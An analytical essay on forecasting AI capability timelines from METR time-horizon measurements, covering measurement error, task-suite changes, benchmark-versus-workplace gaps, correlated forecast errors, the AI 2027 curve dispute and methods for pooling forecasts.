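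A slope fitted to seven systems is uncertain. Removing one system at a time moves it between 1.126 and 1.275, and Costa calculates that a study of this size can reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 31 systems. The slope also depends on the version of the data, since the same regression gives about 1.26 for the seven systems with both values in METR's January table. The March 2026 correction, which lowered the horizons of strong systems most, may explain why Costa's figure is smaller. Costa's method also treats the old horizons as free of error, which tends to flatten a fitted slope, so the true stretching could be greater.

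A forecaster can include this uncertainty in the forecast date. Applying the limits of Costa's interval to 165 days gives a range of 119 to 162 days, and the forecast should use that range instead of a single converted value. The forecaster should also avoid combining old values with new ones. METR had no new measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old values with new values for later systems to calculate its trend since 2019. The doubling time was still 196 days, although the trend since 2023 had changed by a fifth. A forecast should give the suite number for each horizon, and each change of suite requires a set of weak and strong systems that METR has measured on both suites.

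### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR changed its tests again. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite. Earlier in the year, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee doubted that METR could still build software tasks hard enough to measure AI agents through to December.

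The exponential trend continues in the combined data. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A forecast that starts from 40 hours and uses that rate reaches a workmonth in 7.4 months, compared with 13.5 months in the earlier example, which started from 16 hours.

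The new doubling time of 3.6 months does not by itself show that progress has sped up. It lies between METR's two doubling times on suite 1.1, which were 131 days (4.3 months) for systems since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for systems since 2024. A forecaster needs the same systems' values on both suites, and a slope like Costa's, to tell a change of pace from a change of tasks. Any forecast that uses the 3.6-month figure should also report the results of the robustness checks in METR's post.

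The results were weaker where the work called for judgment. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its employees considered none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had described a similar pattern inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they did much worse when they needed strategic judgment.

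A plausible reason for the split is that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to a choice such as which research direction to pursue. Judgment could therefore improve at a different rate from coding, and two tasks are too few to estimate that rate. A forecaster should report such results beside the time horizon, describe the task and the human comparison, and not assume that the 3.6 months apply to them.

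### Prompting, tools and computing budget

Costa says a test score depends jointly on the AI system, the benchmark, its version, the prompting or agent set-up, the computing budget, the scorer and the date. A trend that uses only the system and the date treats the other five as constant.

The software platform used to run the tests can change the measured horizon. When METR switched platforms, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the old task suite rose from 122 minutes to 164, while that of GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. Some of this is chance, because METR reran the tasks. But GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly better on the old platform, and METR suspects that they performed better with its scaffold (the software that gives the system its tools and manages its steps). When METR compared the platforms on the enlarged suite, the differences were very small, so for the systems it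 checked, the platform mattered less than the choice of tasks.

The computing budget could matter more for recent systems. METR limits the time and tokens (the units of text that a system reads and writes) for each attempt, then checks whether the token limit was high enough. Costa warns in a literature review that scores at one fixed budget can understate what systems can do or rank them in the wrong order. Budgets outside the test are growing fast. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). The top tenth used at least $23,000 a day.

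A record of a system's time horizon should name the scaffold, the tools and the token limit used to measure it. If the evaluator has the budget, a second run at a higher token limit is more useful than this description. If the horizon rises, the first value was a lower bound on what the system can do, and the forecaster should record it as one.

### Systems that the public has not seen

Public data can also miss the strongest systems. METR does not test every release (it names Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent systems without a time horizon), and companies use new systems internally before release. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) that METR saw test scores for three internal systems better than any public one during an 11-week review of Anthropic that ended in October 2026.

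Anthropic estimated, using its own index of benchmarks, that its progress since October 2025 had been 1.7 times its previous pace. METR later estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed the difference to its inclusion of unreleased systems, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger thezvi argues that the public systems alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise constant pace, but that the internal systems rule this out. The numbers support a weaker conclusion, because 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval.

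Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report on the grounds that it could help competitors. A forecaster can still deal with the omission by specifying whether the forecast is for a system that exists or one that the public can use. If internal systems are six months ahead on the same trend, the date for existence is six months earlier than the date for public use. That lead is an assumption and needs to be stated separately, with its own range.

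### The gap between benchmark tasks and real work

The largest omission is uncertainty about whether task lengths measured on the benchmark carry over to real work. Naam compared the benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own researchers' use of AI. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, AI systems complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure, and he argues that the gap is growing.

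The benchmark time horizons in these ratios are estimates. Naam derives them from a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that every five points doubles the time horizon at the 80% level. Multiplying his internal figures by his ratios gives benchmark horizons of roughly six and nine hours. METR measured four hours for Mythos Preview.

Readers can check the OpenAI side against the success rates in OpenAI's November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). TechRadar reports those rates for two ranges of task length. The table uses the geometric midpoints of these ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and METR's success curve drawn through the two points.

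| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October curve also gives Naam's figure of 16 minutes, even without his adjustment. It supports his claim that growth is slow at the 80% level, where the implied horizon rose by only about a quarter in seven months. But at the 50% level, the horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark's pace. So whether the gap is growing depends heavily on the success rate the forecaster chooses.

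The 80% values are fragile because they come from extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table. If the October success rate on the shorter tasks were 44% instead of 46%, the implied 80% horizon would fall below nine minutes, while the 50% horizon would still be about 1 hour 49 minutes. The results also depend on the mix of tasks, since agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor a training run and 25% of those to write software for running finished models. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

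Google's data cannot be used for a similar check on growth. Naam takes the nine minutes from a chart released with Gemini 4 Argon, and the chart covers a single period.

Defenders of the benchmark reply that the two sets of hours come from different kinds of people. METR times newcomers to a project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code, and Naam himself cites estimates that an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, ratios of 33 and 41 shrink to about 3 and 4, or less than nine months of progress at a four-month doubling time. If the factor is three, the ratios are still 11 and 14. Human baseline times can also be too short. METR let the people who attempted its research engineering problems use AI assistance. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to another benchmark, points out that this makes people faster and the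 resulting horizons shorter.

The definition of success differs as well. The November figures count assignments that agents completed without human intervention. Two months earlier, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition allows for human direction, so the announcement is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours. A reader who saw only one post would form a very different idea of the company's systems depending on which one it was.

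METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that horizons across all economically valuable work probably span several orders of magnitude. Witkin uses similar admissions in *Against the METR graph* to argue that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He is right that the hours on METR's chart cannot be treated as hours of office work, but his conclusion goes too far, because the implied 50% horizon at OpenAI has grown at a rate similar to the benchmark's.

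A forecast depends mainly on whether the gap is a constant factor. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, which delays every date by about 20 months at a four-month doubling time and leaves the trend intact. If the gap grows, no fixed delay will correct the forecast, and the workplace needs its own doubling time. Because the data cover only seven months at one company, and the results at 50% and 80% point in opposite directions, a forecaster should publish one forecast with a constant gap and one with a growing gap. Each should specify the workplace, whose hours it uses, and whether work done with human help counts as success, with the conversion factor on a separate line.

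## Measuring how far the models disagree

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 as the likely date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). That November, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gave 2027 for AI that could replace a company's whole research staff. The two groups were forecasting different milestones, under different conditions, in different months, so the 23-year gap doesn't measure how far they disagree.

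### One milestone, one condition, one month

The AI Futures date is for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think this will probably happen in 2027. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a broader test, in which AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

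In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered one question and 1,900 the other. The four-year gap comes almost entirely from how the questions define general AI.

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Median or stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 |
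| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

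A forecast's conditions can also affect its median. The Institute's experts give an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and their median of 2050 assumes that it does. If we treat the panel as one forecaster, the unconditional median is the year by which the conditional probability of arrival reaches 62.5% (50/80), which is later than 2050.

Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a forecaster thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, and gives a SAR in 2027 a 60% chance without one and a 10% chance with one, the unconditional chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the thezvi blog, Zvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Some of his apparent disagreement with Lifland and colleagues could come from their assumption that there is no slowdown.

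The month a forecast was made matters because forecasters revise their views as news arrives. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures authors, gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. By November he and his co-authors expected one in 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. The Metaculus and Institute figures predate that report, so comparing them with the November forecast counts new information as disagreement.

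A fairer comparison uses Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Kokotajlo's median was 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That milestone is close to the Institute's and if anything harder to reach, yet his median is still 20 years earlier than that of the Institute's experts. So most of this disagreement is real, unlike the gap between the two Metaculus questions.

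Converting a forecast for one milestone into a forecast for another also depends on a model. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development will place a superhuman researcher and full white-collar automation months apart, while someone who doesn't may place them a decade apart. Comparing forecasters who answered the same question is safer than converting answers to different questions.

### Data, fitting period and curve shape

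Forecasters who agree on what to predict can still use different measurements, use data from different periods, or fit different types of curve. An analyst can find out which of these choices matter by changing them one at a time in a single forecast.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disagrees with METR-based forecasts mainly about which data to use. He would start from companies' records of real work instead of benchmark results, so he and the AI Futures Project would still disagree even if they accepted the same growth curve.

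The choice of fitting period alone can move a forecast date by a year. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a workmonth takes 3.4 doublings. At METR's doubling times for systems since 2019, 2023 and 2024 (196, 131 and 89 days), that would take 22, 15 or 10 months respectively. All three estimates come from one organisation's chart and use the same type of curve. Choosing between them requires a judgement about whether the faster recent pace will last.

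The best example for curve shape is Jonas Moss's early 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, which ended with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. He estimated the difficulty of each task, the ability of each AI system and the path of ability over time in a single statistical model. He tried four paths: a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale, which is the usual exponential; a quadratic and a power law, which both bent upwards from that line; and a saturating curve, which flattened towards a ceiling.

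Moss scored the curves in two ways. The first score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities each curve gave to the outcomes of left-out observations, predicted from the rest of the data. The four curves differed by at most about six points on this score. The second, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, coded as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. All four curves scored about 0.067. A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

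The curves fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. Three of them eventually reach any target, while the saturating curve almost never reaches a one-month horizon. Moss says the choice between them depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

Kwa objected that METR's record goes back to 2019 and that some of the curves would fit the older systems badly. Moss added those systems and refitted the curves. The largest difference between the curves shrank to about three points, but all of them fit poorly around a visible bend in the longer record.

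The tie in Moss's results shows that goodness of fit can't settle the forecast, but it doesn't show that the four curves are equally likely. Each system in Moss's model has its own ability estimate, which depends mostly on that system's many task results, whichever curve is fitted to the group. Predicting one more task result for a known system is therefore a weak test of growth. A harder test would be to fit each curve to systems released before some date and score its predictions for later ones.

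Moss also separates the effect of the choice of curve from the effect of how an 80% horizon is defined. The two definitions give horizons that differ by about a factor of ten. He gave equal weight to the two upward-bending curves and estimated when the 80% horizon would reach 125 years. The average date was June 2030 under one definition and April 2031 under the other. The tenfold difference in the measured level therefore shifted the average date by less than a year, while the saturating curve would have given no date at all.

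### Why agreement can be weak evidence

How much agreement between models is worth depends on how independent their errors are. When all the errors are about the same size, the calculation is short:

> effective number of models = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each model's error has variance σ², the error of the average of n models has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent models, that variance is σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving gives m.

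Five models with a correlation of 0.8 count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent models. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because even a thousand would count as about 1.25.

Suppose that all five forecasts share an error with a standard deviation of two years, and that each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of one year. The correlation between any two forecasts' errors is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The shared error moves all the dates together, so they scatter by only about a year. Dividing that year by √5 gives a standard error of about five months for the average, but the true standard error is √(4 + 1/5), or just over two years.

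Economists have a formula for the same problem. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, split a forecast's uncertainty into two parts:

> uncertainty = disagreement between forecasters + variance of the shocks that hit them all

In the example, the disagreement is 1 and the common variance is 4, so a typical forecaster has a total variance of 5, or a standard deviation of 2.2 years. Shocks accumulate over time, so disagreement is a worse guide to uncertainty for more distant targets.

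METR's report on Anthropic surprised several forecasters. Lifland and colleagues estimate from it that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. thezvi writes that METR's own team was also surprised, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Comparing these forecasts beforehand would not have shown that they were all too low.

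In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), AI experts, the general public and Todd himself all expected slower progress than occurred. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and then only slightly.

A forecaster can roughly estimate the error that a group's members share from how far their dates have moved together. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers to do so. If a group's medians routinely shift by a year between updates, its forecasts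 need an error of at least a year, however well its members agree. A few updates give only a rough estimate, and repeated shifts in one direction suggest bias as well as shocks.

### Tracing shared ancestry

Climate scientists have studied where such correlations come from. In *Climate Model Genealogy* (2013), Reto Knutti and colleagues grouped climate models by how similar their output was and got something like a family tree, with models from the same centre or with shared code close together. The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) that agreement among such models does not justify much extra confidence in a result unless someone has shown that the models would probably have disagreed if the result were wrong.

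AI forecasts can also be related to one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. In November, Lifland and colleagues used six methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will arrive, and got similar dates, from February 2027 to mid-2028. But one method, which extrapolates "research taste" (roughly, skill at choosing what to investigate), is by their own description a simplified version of another, the AI Futures Model. The full model gives February 2027 only when they keep just the runs that match their reading of METR's report. Another method extends a chart that Anthropic published about its own automation. If the errors of the six methods have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, together they provide only as much information as 1.5 independent methods.

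The underlying measurements also come mostly from a few sources. In Costa's audit sample, METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of 71 quantitative events, or 73.2%. The sample includes sixteen sources, but its concentration is equivalent to having 1.85 sources of equal size. Costa calculates this by squaring each source's share, adding the squares to get 0.542, and dividing one by the total. The sample is not a census of AI evaluation, so the percentage does not establish METR's share of the whole field. It also describes where the data come from, whereas the correlation formula concerns how the forecasts err.

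A useful check would be a model built on different data, such as one that ties capability to training compute instead of release dates. But only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's sample have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon, and Costa does not think seven are enough to establish a stable relationship.

Separate measurement programmes can share an error, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is right. METR's time horizon and the ECI both rise faster from about 2024, but Gregory Lewis argues that the tests may have produced both accelerations. He thinks the longer tasks in METR's suite separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than the very short ones do. If so, steady improvement in AI would look like acceleration once systems had mastered the short tasks.

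Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared from 2024, just as AI systems trained to reason step by step arrived. Lewis calculates that the newer benchmarks separate systems about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. He regards the evidence as far from conclusive. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so it has no join between old and new tests. It shows no acceleration, which fits his account. A mathematics-only version of the ECI does show an acceleration, but it also mixes an older, less sharp benchmark with newer ones. Until someone repeats the comparison on a fixed set of tasks that covers both periods, the two indices should count as little more than one piece of evidence for the 2024 acceleration.

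The forecaster should list each model's data, growth rule and authors, and group the models that share them. There are rarely enough past forecasts to properly calculate ρ, the correlation between the models' errors, so trying several values is more honest than choosing one. For example, if ρ is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, five models are equivalent to 1.9, 1.5 or 1.2 independent ones.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 models

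A dispute over one forecast shows how much the choice of curve can matter. Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published the scenario *AI 2027* with a forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the forecast's code.

The main complaint concerned a growth curve that received about 40% of the weight. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then

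> time for n doublings = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The result never exceeds 10T, however large n becomes. The forecast's central value for T was 4.5 months, so every horizon, even a billion years, arrives within 45 months. This limit does not depend on the starting horizon. When a reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

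Such a curve is hard to distinguish from an ordinary exponential at first. If both start at 16 hours with a first doubling time of four months, the exponential reaches 128 hours after a year and the accelerating curve reaches 167. A measurement that could be off by a factor of two can't distinguish them. After two years, the exponential reaches about 1,000 hours and the accelerating curve about 6,600. The accelerating curve becomes infinite at 40 months.

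titotal had other objections. The forecast treated both the 15-minute starting value and the 10% as certain. Its "exponential" version also accelerated, because it assumed that AI would speed up research. When titotal ran that assumption backwards, it implied that AI research in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although one of the authors had put AI's contribution at 3–30%. And the write-up fitted a curve to scores on a research benchmark, while the simulation used dates that the authors had chosen by judgment.

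To show how little the data settled, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, but endorsed none of them. The two authors whose settings titotal used disagreed about the 80% horizon that a superhuman coder would need. One said 1.5 months and the other ten years.

| Growth curve | Date for a horizon of 1.5 months | Date for a horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
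| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, one author's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Dates within a row differ by at most four years, which is the effect of changing the target. Dates within a column differ because the models disagree. In the last column, the first five curves span nine years, and another curve never reaches the target. The forecasts of a 1.5-month horizon in mid-2026 have already proved wrong.

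Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent their model, and dropped one of their arguments for acceleration. Before the critique, Lifland had prepared a revised model that treated the 10% as uncertain. Its medians were 2029 and 2030, and it still gave a superhuman coder a 25–40% chance by the end of 2027.

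They did not change their position on the central point. They argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably far easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so some acceleration is plausible even without data to prove it. They also argued that leaving an important factor out of a forecast because nobody has measured it is not neutral. They thought their model was the least bad one available, and asked what critics would use instead. titotal preferred making plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty over using another model.

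Later results have not proved either side right. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had listed two "huge weaknesses" in their use of time horizons: nobody knew which horizon corresponded to automated coding, and disagreement about acceleration could lead to "vastly different predictions". Both points were close to what titotal had said. Lifland and his colleagues also added methods based on coding speed-ups and revenue. METR's report then led them to conclude that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

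titotal was right that the data did not justify 40% on that particular curve. It doesn't follow that progress would be slower than the authors expected, and a forecaster who rejects a badly supported fast curve still has to decide how much probability to give to fast progress.

### Pooling the forecasts

Once the forecasts share a target, the analyst may want to combine them into a single distribution. The two common methods can give very different results when the models disagree.

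Take one model centred on 2028, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2029, and another centred on 2040, with an interval from 2035 to 2045. Pooling whole distributions means averaging the probabilities that the two models give to each date. Averaging quantiles means averaging the dates at each level of probability, so that the two 10% points, 2027 and 2035, become 2031. With normal distributions and equal weights, the results are:

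| | Pooled distributions | Averaged quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2034 |
| 80% interval | 2027 to 2043 | 2031 to 2037 |
| Chance of arrival by the start of 2030 | 50% | 4% |
| Chance of arrival between 2031 and 2037 | 11% | 80% |

Averaging the quantiles produces a confident forecast for the mid-2030s, which neither model supports. Averaging makes sense if the models are noisy estimates of one quantity, such as several analysts' fits of the same exponential, since the truth may well lie between them. It fails when the models are rival accounts of how AI will develop and only one can be right. In that case the analyst should pool the distributions and show both peaks, because a median of 2030 alone would not show that arrival around then is unlikely.

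Pooling also works when a model's curve never reaches the target, and it is the only workable method for Moss's saturating curve. You can't average 2028 and "never", but a pooled forecast can give half its probability to each.

Models that descend from a common source should each get less weight than an independent model. Suppose that five related models predict 2028 and one unrelated model predicts 2040. Equal weights give the 2028 group 83% of the total. If the five count as 1.2 independent models, their share falls to 1.2/2.2, or about 55%.

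Pooling can also make a forecast too wide. If both forecasters have already broadened their distributions to allow for each other's view, pooling counts the same disagreement twice. The analyst can avoid this by asking each forecaster for a forecast that assumes their own model is correct, and pooling those.

### Ord's case for broad forecasts

Ord argues that most people should hold a broad distribution over timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones, because too many well-informed people disagree for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Someone with that confidence would have to think their peers were very unlikely to see things more clearly than they do, when this happens about half the time. He adds that the experts' own distributions are wide. Kokotajlo's 80% interval in early 2026 ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own, for AI that transforms the world, runs from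 three to 100 years away, with a median of 2038.

Some of the disagreement Ord cites is about definitions. He compares Dario Amodei's forecast of AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things with Ege Erdil's forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. But he also shows forecasts from 2023 in which Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra answered the same question about replacing 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were still far apart, although their distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord suggests that a mixture of the three distributions would be a reasonable forecast.

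Shared errors strengthen his argument. If the experts rely on the same few measurements, the truth can lie outside the range of their medians, so a sensible distribution has to be wider than that range.

The argument is weaker when it gives informed people roughly equal weight. Todd reports that anyone who expected what AI company leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Superforecasters and the public did worst. This is a reason to shift a little weight toward those who forecast better. It doesn't justify a large shift, because 18 months of unexpectedly fast progress is closer to one test than to many, and anyone who happened to be bullish would have looked accurate.

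Disagreement among experts also doesn't justify keeping a forecast equally broad as new evidence arrives. When Ord wrote his essay, before METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by about 2028. In November, he and his co-authors gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. A forecaster who finds the report convincing should shift probability towards the near years, even if other experts have not yet responded.

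Ord is right about distant milestones such as transformative AI, where the curves diverge, the definitions are loose and common shocks have plenty of time to occur. His argument is much weaker for a near target on a fixed scale. Under METR's three doubling times, a workmonth horizon would arrive 10 to 22 months after a 16-hour one. A forecaster who widened that range to decades merely because experts disagree about AGI would discard good information.

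## Calculating how much each kind contributes

The range of 10 to 22 months for a workmonth horizon assumes that the starting value of 16 hours is exact. To include the measurement error, a forecaster needs to know how far it moves the date, which depends on whether the error is a level error or a trend error.

### Level errors

If a level error makes every published horizon too long by a factor of k, correcting it moves the forecast date by

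> shift in date = doubling time × log₂(k)

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. At the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's November update, that moves the date by about 4.3 months. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would move the date by 8.4 months, so level errors shift the date less when progress is fast.

Forecast dates depend on the logarithm of task length, so even very large errors have a limited effect. Naam says the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of real-world tasks by more than 100 times. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, which shifts the date by two years if each doubling takes 3.6 months. Choosing between ordinary averages and geometric means for human times makes a difference of about 25%, according to METR (2026), which shifts the date by only 1.2 months.

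A level error has no effect if the forecaster reads the target on the same test. For example, a forecast might predict when METR's chart will show a horizon of 167 hours. If all of METR's listed task times are 2.3 times too long, the current and target readings are inflated equally, so the number of doublings between them is correct. The error changes the forecast date only if the target is a real month of an employee's work. Errors cancel in this way when all systems share them. A chance error in one system's horizon changes the starting value but not the target, so it changes the date for either kind of target.

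### Trend errors

A 10% error in the doubling time makes the predicted time to reach a target wrong by 10%. A level error of a factor of 2.3 shifts that time by about 1.2 doublings, so the two errors are equal when the target is 12 doublings away. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours, that target is almost 50,000 hours, or 25 years of work. The level error matters more for any nearer target.

Errors in task lengths can cause either a level error or a trend error. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of METR's tasks have no valid human timing and use an expert's estimate instead. Overestimating all task lengths by a factor of two would be a level error, while overestimating mainly the long tasks would be a trend error. Suppose the listed times are right for one-minute tasks, but the overestimate grows steadily with task length and reaches a factor of two for tasks listed at 16 hours. The listed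 times then span 9.9 doublings and the real ones only 8.9, so a measured doubling time of four months should be 4.4 months.

The same mistake can affect METR's 50% and 80% horizons differently. The fitting error that METR (2026) corrected in March was a trend error at the 50% level, but it generally lowered the 80% horizons of all systems, which is closer to a level error.

### The reanalysis of 29 November 2026

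METR treats its human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), tests how much errors in those times matter by giving them a margin of error and carrying it through to the horizons and doubling times.

The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring forward the date when models reach a target horizon, measured in real working hours, by 1.3 to 2 months. METR's own correction for noisy human times lowers recent 50% horizons by perhaps 30%, so the two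 corrections may largely offset each other.

ErnestScribbler discloses that AI wrote practically all of the code, but the code is public, and the main result is mathematically plausible because a common factor does not affect a growth rate. The 10% limit covers only errors in human times. Other choices have changed the trend more. When METR changed its task suite in January, the doubling time for systems since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

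ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would change the doubling time. The people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled than those who attempted the easier ones. If so, the listed times for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks, and METR is understating progress. If this effect grew from nothing for one-minute tasks to a factor of two for 16-hour tasks, a measured doubling time of four months should be 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

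A comment on *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* raises the related problem that the people METR times are newcomers to a project, who spend time finding their way around before starting the work itself. If that takes eight minutes, tasks that take a newcomer 10 and 20 minutes would take an insider 2 and 12, a sixfold difference instead of a twofold one. Progress measured in insiders' hours would then be faster than METR's chart shows, although the commenter could imagine the effect working in other ways too. Overestimating the length of long tasks would have the opposite effect, so a forecaster should allow for error in the trend in both directions.

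### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance combines the two kinds of uncertainty. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. For a set of growth models, the law gives

> total variance = average variance within models + variance between the models' means

The first term measures how much the date varies under a single growth model because the starting value is uncertain. The second measures how far apart the models' central dates are.

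Suppose the current horizon is 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and the target is 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. Suppose also that METR's three doubling times are equally likely, that each is exact and constant, and that the error in the starting horizon is independent of the doubling time. If the 95% interval for the starting horizon runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, or one doubling either way, and the error is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the error's standard deviation is 1/1.96, or 0.51 doublings.

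| Trend fitted to systems since | Doubling time | Mean wait | Standard deviation due to starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 338 days | 45 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 498 days | 67 days |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 746 days | 100 days |

Squaring the numbers in the last column and averaging them gives a variance within models of about 5,500. The three mean waits have a variance of about 28,200. Measurement error therefore accounts for 16% of the total variance of 33,700. The standard deviation of the date is 184 days, or about six months.

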